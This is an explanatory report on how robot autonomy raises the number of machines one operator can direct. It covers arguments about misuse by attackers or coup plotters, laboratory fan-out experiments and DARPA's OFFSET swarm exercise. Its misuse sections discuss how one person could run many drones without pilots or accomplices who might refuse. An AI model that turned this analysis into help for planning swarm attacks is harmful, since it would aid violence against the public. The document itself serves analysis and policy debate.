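# How AI autonomy changes the number of robots one person can direct

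## The operator-to-unit ratio and why it matters for misuse

The operator-to-unit ratio is the number of robots that one person, the operator, directs at the same time. A unit is a single robot, such as a drone, a ground vehicle, a self-driving car or a household machine. A person directing forty units has a ratio of one to forty. Remotely controlled machines long needed at least one operator each. A military drone, for example, commonly took one person to fly it and another to run its cameras. The ratio rises as robots do more on their own, because each one needs less of the operator's attention.

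Companies and armed forces pursue higher ratios to reduce the number of operators they need. A higher ratio also means that someone who wants to cause harm and can direct forty machines no longer has to find thirty-nine other pilots. Researchers disagree about how much this matters, mostly because they disagree about what limited such people before.

### Direct control, supervisory control and collective command

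Under direct control, the operator steers one robot continuously from a distance, as a child does with a radio-controlled car. Driving the car takes both hands and nearly all of the child's attention, so one child can't drive two at once. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating the operation of complex engineering systems, concludes that direct control does not scale to large teams of aircraft. It cites a baseline of at least one operator per vehicle, which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, reported for military drones.

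Under supervisory control, the operator sets goals, the robots pursue them, and the operator steps in when one needs help. The owner of a robot vacuum cleaner picks the rooms, leaves, and comes back when it gets stuck. One owner could run a vacuum on every floor of a house this way, as long as they didn't all get stuck at the same time. DARPA tried the approach with aircraft in a programme called Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment. According to *GURU*, one mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, and some of the trials took place without communications or GPS.

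Collective command is one instruction to a group, which then divides the work among its members. For example, a teacher can tell a class to put the chairs away without saying who takes which chair. With robots, the person often specifies an outcome. *Collaboration in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026), a survey, describes interfaces on which the operator sketches a shape, or sets how densely robots should cover each part of an area, and the robots work out their own positions. In *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025), people guided a swarm from a tablet by marking grid squares for it to avoid and swiping to push the robots within a certain radius. *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026) adds an intermediary between the person and the group. Participants played a virtual-reality shepherding game in which they directed a sheepdog, which moved the flock.

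When an operator gives one order to a whole group, including a fortieth robot takes almost no extra work. The extra work comes later, when one of the forty goes wrong and the operator has to find out which one and why. Real systems also mix these kinds of control. In one demonstration from the survey, a robot takes a product apart in preset steps while a person steers a second robot by hand to drag and carry things. A reader would learn little about what that person is doing from a single operator-to-unit ratio.

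### What a quoted ratio counts

Two organisations can both report a ratio of "one to forty" and mean quite different things. Suppose a delivery firm owns 400 robots. One afternoon, 300 are out on the streets, ten operators are on duty, and at a given moment six robots are waiting for help.

- Units owned per operator on duty: 400 divided by ten, or one to forty. This includes robots on the charger and in the repair shop.
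- Units active at once per operator: 300 divided by ten, or one to thirty. This is the operator-to-unit ratio proper.
- Units needing attention at once: six robots among ten operators, so fewer than one each.

The number of robots owned is the easiest count to inflate. The firm could buy another 400 robots, leave them in storage and advertise a ratio of one to eighty. An operator can manage thirty robots only because few need attention at once, and that number can change within a minute. If a network fault stops a hundred robots together, each operator has ten waiting.

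All of these figures leave out the crew, the people who prepare, launch and repair the units. If one operator directs forty drones while twelve people charge, carry, set out and repair them, the operator-to-unit ratio is one to forty, but the ratio of all the people involved to drones is about one to three. Better autonomy in flight reduces the number of operators needed but not the work of charging the drones, so the two groups need to be counted separately. Some robotics researchers prefer to ask how many people a fixed number of robots requires. This makes the crew harder to overlook, and it is often the better question for misuse because everyone who charges the batteries may also know what the drones are for.

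### The scale argument

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) says that more autonomy enables "a greater amount of damage to be done by a single person". It calls an AI system scalable if, once the system can do a task, more computing power or more copies let it do the task many more times. By contrast, it points out, no team of people could realistically choose the flight path of every drone in a swarm. One of its scenarios is therefore a single person launching an attack with many autonomous drones. The report also says that robots already made precise attacks from a distance possible without AI, and that autonomy magnifies this existing threat.

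In *Robots in war*, Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell (2016) calls a weapon scalable if having many more of it is enough to increase its impact. According to Russell, a million Kalashnikovs need a million soldiers with something like a nation-state behind them, while a million autonomous weapons need only a few people to acquire and program them, with no pilots or support personnel. The Future of Life Institute's *10 reasons why autonomous weapons must be stopped* similarly argues that the harm depends solely on the number of weapons, not on how many people are available to operate them.

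In an interview with Crowder (2017), Russell said that such weapons turn into weapons of mass destruction "because you can launch as many as you want". He later used the phrase "as many weapons as they can afford" before the House of Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023), which is more exact because it includes a limit on the number.

Roughly, the number of machines a group can use at once is the smallest of three quantities: the machines it has, the machines its operators can direct (operators multiplied by the ratio), and the machines its crew can get ready. A group with five operators, fifty machines and enough crew for all of them can use five machines at one to one and all fifty at one to ten. A higher ratio, such as one to forty, adds nothing unless the group gets more machines. The scale argument amounts to a claim that operators have usually been the smallest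 of the three. Russell's "no support personnel" adds the claim that the crew will not become the limit instead. This second claim is less convincing, because somebody has to unpack a million weapons.

### The accomplice argument

People asked to take part in an abuse of power can refuse, or tell others about it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that the need for many people's cooperation is a check on abuse, and that AI could remove it. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its AI models to behave, makes the same argument about the soldiers, officials and citizens on whom illegitimate rulers have relied: "The need for cooperation acts as a natural check". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, quoted in Salon (2026), says that constitutional protections in the military depend on "humans who would, we hope, disobey illegal orders",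 and he fears that fully autonomous weapons may not preserve those protections. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, his main concern about such weapons is that there could be too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could operate a drone army.

Reducing the number of people a plan needs can greatly increase the chance that nobody refuses or informs. In a made-up example, each participant has a 2% chance of refusing or informing, independently of the others. The chance that none of *n* people does either is then 0.98 to the power *n*. If a plan uses 100 machines and each needs its own pilot, that chance is about 13%. If one pilot can direct 20 machines, the plan needs only five pilots and the chance rises to about 90%. If those five also need 20 people to prepare and launch the machines, *n* is 25 and the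 chance falls to about 60%.

This result depends heavily on the 2% figure. At 0.2%, the plan with 100 pilots gets through 82% of the time and the plan with five 99% of the time, so the ratio matters much less. The calculation also assumes that people decide independently, which is doubtful because people in a group watch one another, and one refusal can set off several. The argument fits some kinds of misuse better than others. Davidson and colleagues and Anthropic are writing about seizures of power, which depend on soldiers and officials who never chose to join a plot. A terrorist cell picks its members for commitment, so they are less likely to refuse, though a larger cell still gives the police more potential informants.

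The calculation also leaves out the attacker's reluctance. Brundage and colleagues observe that even military drone operators, who have to watch their targets and fire, frequently develop post-traumatic stress. They suggest that more people may be willing to attack if autonomy spares them that experience.

### The sceptics' case

Sceptics can accept this arithmetic and still doubt that a shortage of pilots was ever the main constraint. Some of the best support for their view comes from Russell, in the same evidence to the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee. He said that a group converting civilian drones at small scale would get "no particular advantage" from autonomy, because it could use human pilots, who would do the job better for the foreseeable future. He did not think the Islamic State could have set up a factory to make millions of autonomous weapons, and he said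 mass production was what needed to be prevented. This suggests that the constraint is the supply of machines. However, his judgement about pilots dates from June 2023, and progress in autonomy is more likely to undermine it than the rest of his evidence.

Paul Scharre, who led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, argued the other side of the debate but reached a similar conclusion. In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), he expected armed groups to launch more drone attacks, at larger scales and with more autonomy, but thought they were unlikely to obtain enough drones, or good enough ones, to justify the term "weapons of mass destruction."

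An attacker also has to obtain both a drone and something dangerous for it to carry, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge, and developed countries have fairly effective controls on explosives. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, says terrorist groups are mostly conservative about technology because a failed experiment wastes scarce resources and can expose the whole network. Guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade. CSIS agrees that AI lets smaller groups do work that once took more people, which is the core of the scale argument. But it argues that advanced operations also need trust, coordination, financing and real-world experience, which AI does not supply. It expects a modest rise in the competence of lower-level actors. A 2026 article in CTC Sentinel, West Point's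 journal on terrorism, likewise finds limited evidence that generative AI fundamentally alters terrorism. However, the article is mostly about language models, so it is more relevant to propaganda and planning than to the control of machines.

The sceptics' argument about communications is weaker. An operator who steers or supervises forty units needs working links to them, and jamming or distance can break those links. But a robot that can carry on alone needs the link less, as DARPA's trials without communications suggest. Autonomy can therefore make up for poor communications, but not for a shortage of explosives.

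The strongest point against the scale argument is that very high ratios do not require much machine intelligence. The World Economic Forum's *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms* (2022) noted that displays of more than 3,000 small, centrally controlled drones were becoming routine at corporate events. These shows follow a plan prepared in advance and need little attention per drone once they start. A simple pre-programmed launch at fixed places would work the same way. If an attacker wants only that, operator attention is not the limit, and better autonomy adds little. It adds more when the situation changes after take-off, because a fixed plan cannot respond. The article draws an alarming conclusion from large numbers of machines, and the light shows do not contradict it, though they suggest that the number of machines is more worrying than the number of pilots.

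Fishman (2026), in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, takes a middle position. Brian Fishman, who used to run Facebook's work against terrorist groups, expects AI and better robots to let "ever-smaller groups" use targeted violence from a distance, in relatively simple attacks. On this view, the ratio could matter even if nobody ever launches a thousand drones, because one person who can manage three is already a new problem. Fishman discloses a commercial interest, having co-founded a company that sells safety services to AI firms.

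### Evidence that would favour each side

A large attack is weak evidence for the scale argument on its own, because a large crew or a fixed flight plan could also explain it. Finding groups that had machines in storage but too few people to fly them would support the argument. So would a rise in the number of machines used per person involved, including crew, while the groups' budgets stayed flat. That rise would be stronger evidence if the machines had responded to changing conditions, because a group would otherwise need pilots to do that.

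The sceptics' case would be stronger if armed groups kept flying only a few drones, each with its own pilot, long after software for directing more had become cheap and easy to get. It would also be stronger if the attacks with the most machines turned out to follow preset routes, if crew sizes rose in proportion to fleet sizes, or if most failed plots failed because the plotters couldn't get the parts, money or explosives they needed.

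Testing the accomplice argument requires different evidence, on how past plots were discovered. If participants gave most of them away, and plots with fewer people leaked less often, then letting each person direct more robots would remove a real protection. If police mostly discovered plots through purchases or intercepted messages, needing five pilots instead of a hundred would help a plotter much less than the calculation suggests.

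## Experiments on how many robots one person can handle

For more than twenty years, researchers have been measuring how many robots one operator can direct. They usually ask volunteers to do a job such as searching a maze with simulated robots, and count how many robots each volunteer keeps busy. People who direct robots individually can usually handle fewer than ten. They can direct many more when one command moves a whole group, but they then give up most of their control over each robot.

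### The fan-out equation

Most of this work builds on a short paper from Brigham Young University. Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, used that word for the number of robots one person can control at the same time, and proposed that it depends on two durations:

fan-out = activity time ÷ interaction time

Activity time is how long a robot makes useful progress after an instruction, and interaction time is how long the operator must attend to it each time. If a robot works for 60 seconds per instruction and each instruction takes the operator 10 seconds, the operator can direct six robots in turn without any of them stopping.

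Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into four parts:

- Monitoring and selection: looking over all the robots and picking the one to help next.
- Context switching: recalling what that robot was doing and what has gone wrong.
- Problem solving: working out what it should do now.
- Command expression: entering the instruction.

Using ordinary desktop software mostly involves solving problems and entering commands. When a person directs a second robot, monitoring and context switching also become a burden. In the researchers' experience, entering commands was a minor part of the total work when people had several robots to look after.

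Activity time differs from neglect time, which is how long an operator can ignore a robot before its performance drops too far. A robot may be working perfectly well while its operator watches it nervously, in which case it is active but not neglected. The two are related as follows:

activity time = overlap × interaction time + neglect time

Overlap is the share of the interaction time during which the robot is also working. A car moves while its driver steers, so the overlap is complete. The driver can look away only for a moment, so neglect time is close to zero. Activity time is therefore about equal to interaction time and fan-out is about one, which is why one person can't drive two cars. A factory robot does nothing during a day of setup, so its overlap is zero, but it may then run for months.

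Neglect time was hard to measure. At first Olsen and Wood put a robot at a random place, gave it a random goal and timed it until it arrived or got stuck. This overestimated how long people left robots alone. People stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end, and they set short, safe goals because they didn't trust it with long ones. Olsen and Wood therefore switched to activity time, which they measured from each command until the robot stopped or received another command. Activity time depends partly on how much the operator trusts the robot. A robot that could work alone for ten minutes has an activity time of one minute if its operator redirects it every minute.

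### Races through a maze

To test the equation, Olsen and Wood built three kinds of simulated robot. The simple robot headed straight for its goal and stopped at the first obstacle. The bouncing robot glanced off obstacles and kept trying to get closer to its goal, but dead ends trapped it. The planning robot could see obstacles within a certain radius and worked out a path around them. Users controlled all three the same way, by dragging a marker to where the robot should go. Each part of the maze stayed dark until a robot visited it, and the robots had to touch every hidden target.

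Some early volunteers collected their pay without trying very hard, so Olsen and Wood held races with cash prizes. In the first competition, eight people each ran eight races with 18 robots and ten targets. Olsen and Wood deliberately provided more robots than anyone could use at once, so that the average number working would give an estimate of fan-out. A second competition used mazes with fewer obstacles.

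| Robot | Obstacle density | Fan-out | Activity time | Interaction effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 35% | 1.46 | 4.36 | 3.06 |
| Bouncing | 35% | 2.94 | 7.82 | 2.77 |
| Planning | 35% | 5.11 | 14.42 | 2.88 |
| Simple | 22% | 1.84 | 4.99 | 2.88 |
| Bouncing | 22% | 3.36 | 11.36 | 3.38 |
| Planning | 22% | 9.09 | 24.18 | 2.69 |

In the harder maze, better software let one person keep three and a half times as many robots going. Removing some obstacles raised the fan-out of the planning robots, meaning the number one person could keep going, from 5.11 to 9.09 with the same software. A fan-out figure therefore applies to a robot in a particular environment and can be badly wrong in a different one.

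The last column tests the equation. Olsen and Wood could not time interaction directly, because it mostly happens in the operator's head, so they rearranged the equation to divide activity time by fan-out and called the result interaction effort. Results for a single kind of robot can't test the equation, because some value of interaction effort will always make it true. But all three kinds had the same controls. If interaction effort depends on the controls, as Olsen and Wood assumed, it should be the same however clever the robot is. It stayed near 3, with no statistically significant difference between the robots in either competition.

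Interaction effort, the average length of a spell of activity divided by the average number of active robots, is the average time between commands. This is because each command starts one spell, so the average number of active robots equals the rate of commands multiplied by the average length of a spell. In effect, people gave a command about every three seconds (assuming the table is in seconds) whether their robots were stupid or clever. That regularity is real, but it isn't a direct measurement of attention. With eight people in each competition, the lack of a significant difference is also weak evidence that there was none.

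Two more competitions showed where the equation fails. In the first, Olsen and Wood shrank the display so that people had to scroll around the maze. Interaction effort rose for every robot, as expected with worse controls, but by 46% for the simple robots and only about 25% for the others. Fan-out for the simple robots fell to 1.12, so people did little more than steer one robot.

Olsen and Wood then changed the robots' speed. Tripling the speed of the simple robot cut fan-out from 2.54 to 0.89, so the operator couldn't keep even one robot moving all the time. The robot was as intelligent as before, but it reached the next obstacle sooner. For the bouncing robots, a fivefold increase in speed cut fan-out from 4.44 to 1.62, and interaction effort also fell, from 3.51 to 2.53. Olsen and Wood explain that people directing fewer robots spent less effort on monitoring and context switching. If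 so, interaction time grows with the number of robots, and fan-out can't be calculated by dividing by a fixed interaction time.

### What each extra robot costs

Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, thought that the need to regain the context of each robot was probably the biggest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots became. They also warned against treating a long neglect time as an end in itself. For instance, slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time but doesn't get it to the target any faster.

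An invented example shows how much a small monitoring cost can matter. Suppose each robot works for 600 seconds after an instruction, and each instruction takes 10 seconds. The simple equation gives 60 robots. Now suppose that every robot in the team adds half a second to each interaction, because the operator has one more robot to glance at. With *n* robots an interaction takes 10 + 0.5*n* seconds, and the limit is the value of *n* for which

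*n* = 600 ÷ (10 + 0.5*n*)

One person can handle about 26 robots. With that many, each interaction takes 23 seconds, and the activity time of 600 seconds divided by 23 is about 26. If better autonomy makes the activity time four times as long, the simple equation gives 240 robots, but the limit with monitoring is 60.

| | Activity time 600 s | Activity time 2,400 s |
|---|---|---|
| No monitoring cost | 60 robots | 240 robots |
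| 10 s, plus 0.5 s per robot | 26 | 60 |
| 5 s, plus 0.5 s per robot | 30 | 64 |
| 10 s, plus 0.25 s per robot | 33 | 80 |

Once the team is large, monitoring takes up most of each interaction, and the limit grows roughly with the square root of the activity time, so doubling the number of robots takes about four times the activity time. The table also shows that a better display helps more as the robots improve. With the longer activity time, halving the fixed 10 seconds adds four robots, while halving the monitoring time adds twenty.

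The maze races don't settle whether directing more robots takes extra monitoring effort. The speed tests suggest it does, but the highest fan-out, 9.09, went with an interaction effort of only 2.69. Olsen and Wood note that smarter robots take over some of the problem solving. This could have hidden the extra monitoring effort, in which case interaction effort stayed near 3 partly by coincidence. The next set of experiments found almost no rise in interaction time, but a large rise in something the original equation leaves out.

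### Robots that wait for help

In *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007), twelve people directed teams of two, four, six or eight simulated robots in eight-minute sessions. The robots had to fetch objects from an unknown maze. To pick up an object, the operator had to find a city on a map of the United States, a task that stood in for checking a robot's camera images. Participants scored a point for each object and lost a point for each robot still in the maze when time ran out.

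Crandall and Cummings measured how long each robot received attention, worked alone, and then waited for its operator. The last two columns below are calculated from their average times.

| Robots | Interaction time | Neglect time | Waiting time | Share of robot's time spent waiting | Share of operator's time in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.2 s | 22.3 s | 8.7 s | 18% | 74% |
| 4 | 16.9 s | 36.6 s | 26.9 s | 33% | 84% |
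| 6 | 15.8 s | 44.7 s | 45.0 s | 43% | 90% |
| 8 | 15.7 s | 52.2 s | 67.6 s | 50% | 93% |

Interaction time fell slightly as teams grew. The display put a warning beside any robot that needed something, which probably kept monitoring easy. But with eight robots, the operator was busy almost constantly, and each robot spent half its time waiting. On average, only four of the eight were doing useful work or receiving attention, compared with 3.4 in a team of six.

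Neglect time more than doubled between the smallest and largest teams, even though the robots were identical. *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) gives two reasons. People with only two robots tended to micromanage them, which shortened neglect time. People with more robots sent them deeper into the maze, so each trip took longer. The number of objects collected levelled off at six robots, and teams of six or eight lost more robots than smaller teams did. People with more robots were also worse at choosing which one to help. Teams of four to six robots performed best overall.

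None of the available formulas predicted this reliably. One common version of the fan-out equation divides neglect time by interaction time and adds one. It gave about 2.5 robots from the two-robot sessions and 4.3 from the eight-robot sessions, so the predicted limit depended on how many robots people already had. A corrected version adds waiting time to interaction time before dividing:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

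The averages in the table give a more consistent estimate, between 1.6 and 1.8 robots for every team size, but that is less than half the real figure. One likely reason is that the formula counts a robot's waiting as operator time, even though the operator is free to help another robot while one waits. Crandall and Cummings also tried a method based on how well the robots performed. It came closer but was still not dependable, predicting three robots from the data for most team sizes and five from the data for one size.

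The researchers point out that the best number also depends on what a lost robot is worth. A rescue team wants its robots back, while someone who wants to cause harm may regard them as disposable and accept more losses in order to use more of them at once. Laboratory limits might therefore understate the number such a person would try to direct. But participants with eight robots collected no more objects than those with six, so ignoring losses would have gained them very little.

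Directing as many robots as possible has drawbacks. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out* (Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, 2010), 48 people searched simulated buildings for bombs, and in some sessions also searched the ground outside for mines. A person working alone with six robots kept about 3.5 of them active. People who shared the six robots with a partner kept 2.2 active each and found fewer bombs per person, though the difference in bombs found was not significant. In the harder version, with 14 robots, people in pairs answered 42% more questions on a side task and felt less time pressure. Whetten and colleagues conclude that operators may do better with some spare capacity. An operator who is busy 93% of the time has very little capacity left to respond if three robots fail at once.

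### One command or many

All these equations assume that the operator deals with robots one at a time. Sycara and Lewis, in *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, sort tasks by how the effort of command grows as robots are added. They borrow the notation computer scientists use for the running time of algorithms:

- Constant effort, or O(1). This covers collective command, such as drawing an area on a map for the robots to search.
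- Effort proportional to the number of robots, or O(n). Setting a separate route for each of ten independent robots takes about ten times as long as setting one.
- Effort that grows faster than the number of robots, or O(>n). If two robots push a box and one moves its corner too far, the operator has to correct with the other, and then the first needs attention again.

Fan-out, the number of robots one person can direct, is a useful measure for tasks where the operator's effort grows in proportion to the number of robots. When the effort stays the same however many robots there are, which is the case the scale argument describes, there is hardly a limit to calculate. Sycara and Lewis expect control to be extremely difficult, even for small teams, when robots depend closely on one another and can't coordinate by themselves.

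Becker, Ertel and McLurkin (2014), in *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments*, show two of these patterns with the same kind of control. In their online games the arrow keys pushed every robot on the screen in the same direction. Players could steer anywhere from one to 500 robots to shove an object through a maze, and were fastest with about 130. In another game players had to get each of up to ten robots into a set position, and the time needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of robots. So a single command can move hundreds of robots cheaply as long as nobody minds where each one ends up. (The site recorded only completed games, so the harder versions probably look easier than they were.)

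Players also finished faster if they saw only the average position and spread of a hundred robots instead of every robot. This fits the idea that monitoring takes a lot of effort, and suggests that a good display for a large group should hide most of the individual robots.

Designers largely fix a swarm's behaviour in advance, which makes it hard to influence later. Sycara and Lewis give this as a reason for caution about group commands. In one of their experiments, 32 people directed a simulated swarm that gathered information from random locations. A simple program written for the task beat the human operators in open spaces, but in cluttered spaces, people who could select some of the robots and give them new orders beat the program. This advantage required them to direct parts of the swarm separately again, rather than as one group.

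The type of effort can also change within one mission. Sending robots to search an area may take one command, but Sycara and Lewis class identifying victims and approving targets as proportional tasks, because someone has to look at each case. Careful human judgement therefore doesn't scale, but an operator who doesn't care who gets hurt can skip it. The number of robots a conscientious operator can handle is thus a poor guide to how many a reckless one could.

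Language models may make group commands easier to give, but the evidence so far is mostly about how the machines perform. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) turns one written instruction into a mission for up to five drones. Its 255 test missions were simulated and involved no human operators, so its effect on operator workload is untested. A military exercise used group commands with about a hundred real robots.

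### Experiments since 2025

*How many Robots is too many?*, by Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski, reviews literature published since 2000 on systems in which one person controls several robots. Of the 658 records they found, 35 met their criteria. The newest experiments use better equipment than the maze races, but they are still small and mostly simulated.

In *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), six experienced drone pilots wore a mixed-reality headset that showed a miniature city with their drones flying over it. The drones inspected buildings automatically, and the pilots stepped in for problems such as a lost GPS signal. Each pilot supervised fleets of five, ten and fifteen simulated drones for seven minutes at a time. The researchers paused the simulation to ask the pilots questions such as how many drones had stopped and why.

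| Drones | Score for awareness of drone status (0 to 1) | Inspection points covered per drone | Workload (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86 | 39.6 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 38.2 | 5.8 |
| 15 | 0.61 | 32.1 | 6.3 |

Xu and colleagues put the manageable range at five to ten drones. One licensed pilot was comfortable with five and thought ten was near the limit, adding "15 I only do in a simulator." The drop in output per drone at fifteen drones is weaker evidence of overload than the loss of awareness. The buildings had only 532 inspection points, so fifteen drones could average at most about 35 each, however well the pilot managed them. Olsen and Wood called this task saturation, meaning there isn't enough work for more robots. The loss of awareness came earlier, between five and ten drones, while output per drone hardly changed, so an operator can apparently lose track of a fleet well before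 its results get worse.

Xu and colleagues spread their GPS failures over each session. Correlated demand, when many robots need help at the same moment, is harder to handle. In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) had 23 people with no experience of such work help one to four simulated self-driving cars through roadworks. All the requests arrived together, and participants had two minutes to deal with them. As the number of requests rose, participants missed more of them, neglected cars for longer, and had a higher workload.

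Workload and neglect depended heavily on how people gave instructions. Depending on the version, they drew the car's path with the mouse, clicked points along it, or chose from paths that the car suggested. Choosing a suggested path produced the lowest workload and the least neglect. When people drew the path, the number of missed requests rose steeply at four cars. The suggestions moved problem solving from the person to the car, which is how Olsen and Wood expected smarter robots to reduce the person's work. But Colley and colleagues had found in pilot tests that four simultaneous requests were already highly demanding.

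The number of robots can also change during a job, as some fail and others arrive. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) tested how people cope with this in two online studies with 34 participants. Each participant watched a series of seven-second clips in which drones of four colours flocked across the screen. Partway through, one drone vanished. The participant then reported its colour and rated the mental workload from 1 to 7.

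In the first study, 16 people saw groups of 4 to 20 drones, and the number changed by two or stayed the same from one clip to the next. In the second, 18 people saw 8 to 24 drones, with jumps of up to 16. The researchers compared each result with those from clips that had the same number of drones but followed no change. They expected workload to stay high after a swarm shrank, people to find a large swarm easier if it had grown gradually, and bigger jumps to move workload further from normal.

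After small changes in the number of drones, the direction of the change had little effect on accuracy but did affect how hard the task felt. Twelve drones tended to feel easier, or no harder, when the previous clip had shown ten, and harder, or no easier, when it had shown fourteen. The same pattern appeared with changes of four, though the workload carried over after a decrease was less clear. With changes of eight or more, the workload ratings no longer showed this pattern, but accuracy fell after increases and improved after decreases.

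Hunt and colleagues interpret this as a mental reset caused by the shock of a large change, and count all three expectations as supported, but the third seems only partly supported. They had predicted that workload would differ more from normal after larger jumps, and it differed less. Only the accuracy results fit, and the paper reports standard errors but no significance tests. The task was also pure monitoring, as they acknowledge, and software could do much of that in practice. Still, the study suggests that a ratio measured with a fixed number of robots may not hold when the number jumps.

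Robots that practise a task need a person to rescue them when they fail, so robot-learning laboratories now also need to know how many robots one person can handle. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) reports how long one robot ran on each of four tasks and how much human help it needed. On the task that was easiest to supervise, it ran for 2,472 seconds with 21 seconds of help. From these figures, the paper estimates that ten robots would take 8.5% to 31% of one operator's time, depending on the task. Dividing running time by help time, as in the original fan-out equation, would give a theoretical limit of 32 to 118 robots per person. But nobody ran ten robots together, and the paper cautions that averages set no upper limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting time.

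Actual staffing in another laboratory assigns far fewer robots to each person. In the usual arrangement in *HELP* (2026), two people supervise twelve robots at once. One wears a virtual-reality headset and takes control of robots that get into trouble. The other walks the floor, spots robots that are about to fail, and resets them by hand. That is twelve robots per person if only the headset operator is counted, or six if both people are.

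## The OFFSET exercise: one commander, about a hundred robots

In laboratory tests, people who direct robots one at a time rarely manage ten. In November 2021, single operators each directed about ninety real robots and some simulated ones in a mock town at Fort Campbell, an army base on the border of Kentucky and Tennessee. They did this mostly by giving orders to groups of robots and using plans their team had written beforehand. The exercise produced the first known measurements of how hard such an operator works in the field.

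The exercise was the last in OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET), a programme that DARPA started in 2017. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) describes the agency's aim of giving small infantry units large teams of air and ground robots. The target was up to 250 robots across eight city blocks. Two contractors, Raytheon BBN and Northrop Grumman, built separate systems.

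More is public about how hard Raytheon BBN's operators worked. *Immersive Interaction Interface (I3)* (Walker, Hamell and colleagues, 2023) describes the display those operators used. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports their workload and answers the question in its title with "Yes!" Members of the team that built the system wrote both papers, so they were assessing their own work.

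### How one command became many tasks

The robots were small quadcopters and wheeled rovers, mostly off-the-shelf models costing between about $750 and $3,900 each. The operator, whom the team called the swarm commander, wore a virtual-reality headset in an upstairs room and could not see the robots directly. The mission was to search the town for information, then find and secure a particular target. AprilTags, printed square codes that cameras read easily, represented clues, civilians, hostile fighters and explosive devices. Some tags had Bluetooth transmitters that could put a nearby robot out of play until a simulated medic revived it.

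The commander gave most orders as tactics, which are named behaviours such as surveying a building or patrolling a route. Walker and colleagues give the example of a building survey, which took as few as two clicks:

1. The commander points a hand controller at a building in the virtual town and clicks on it, then clicks again to request the survey.
2. The display software passes the request to the dispatcher, a central program, and fills in default settings for anything the commander left out, such as flying height and the maximum number of drones.
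3. The dispatcher looks for drones that have the right cameras, enough battery and no other job, and that are close by. It assigns one with a downward-facing camera to the roof and four with forward-facing cameras to the walls.
4. Each drone works out its own route, climbs above the rooftops, flies to the building and comes down to look for tags.
5. When a drone recognises a tag, it sends back a short notice, and an icon appears at that spot in the virtual town.
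6. The drones return to the launch area by themselves when they finish.

For the start of a mission, the team wrote a mission plan in advance that combined many tactics, and ideally rehearsed it in simulation. Some tactics began immediately, some when earlier ones ended, and others when the commander gave a signal. On 16 November, one plan assigned eight tactics, each to several robots, within moments of the start. The next day, a commander sent simulated robots to the west, east and centre of the town with three signals in about a minute.

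One commander told Adams and colleagues that running a plan was fairly low workload, but that anxiety was high at the start because a single wrong signal could have serious consequences. The display offered no real way to amend a running plan, so if the robots found something unexpected, the commander had to issue new tactics. Much of the high ratio of robots to people therefore came from thinking that other people had done beforehand, as in a drone light show. Unlike light-show drones, these robots found their own way around obstacles and reacted to some of what they met.

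The display limited how many things the commander had to look at. It showed the town as a scale model that the commander could turn, enlarge and see inside. Robots carrying out the same tactic appeared as one group in a shared colour, and details such as battery level appeared only when the commander pointed at a robot. The software hid unimportant tags and kept a running count of robots at the top of the view.

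As a shift went on, the commander spent more time on individual robots. The dispatcher could not detect some faults that the commander could guess from a robot's earlier behaviour, so the commander chose working robots by hand. Other jobs needed a rover within a couple of feet of a tag. Commanders issued 147 tactics per shift in the final exercise, up from 33 in an earlier one. Walker and colleagues reasonably treat the increase as a sign that the display had improved, but it also shows how busy the commander was. Shifts lasted from one hour to three and a half, so the commander issued a tactic every 25 to 85 seconds on average.

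### Measuring the commander's workload

Adams and colleagues collected data during twelve shifts from two commanders, who usually took turns. Each commander wore a microphone that recorded speech and a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture. A meter on the table measured noise. About every ten minutes, an experimenter asked the commander to rate workload, stress and fatigue from 1 to 7.

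An algorithm used the sensor readings to estimate mental, physical, listening and speaking workload, added a value for visual workload, and combined them into a score every five seconds. A score of 60 or more counted as overload, and 25 or less as underload. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1%) were in overload and none in underload. Adams and colleagues report 3.2%, which is 377 divided by the number of normal estimates.

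The same paper's abstract describes the commanders as crossing the overload threshold "frequently". That is consistent with the small share of time they spent in overload, because they entered it in eight of the twelve shifts, sometimes repeatedly, but usually left it quickly. At five seconds each, the 377 estimates add up to about 31 minutes in 17 hours. The longest unbroken spell lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds. Adams gives the same explanation in Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, saying that the crossings were frequent but lasted "just for a few minutes at a time".

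Overload was more common than average in some periods. On 16 November, distinguished visitors came to watch, and the team tried to launch every working robot immediately and keep as many as possible moving. During the first 35 minutes, 16% of the estimates were in overload. Robots blocked one another above the launch area, and the commander stepped in early to clear the jam, although commanders usually let the robots sort it out themselves. After the visitors moved on, the share of estimates in overload fell to about 5%.

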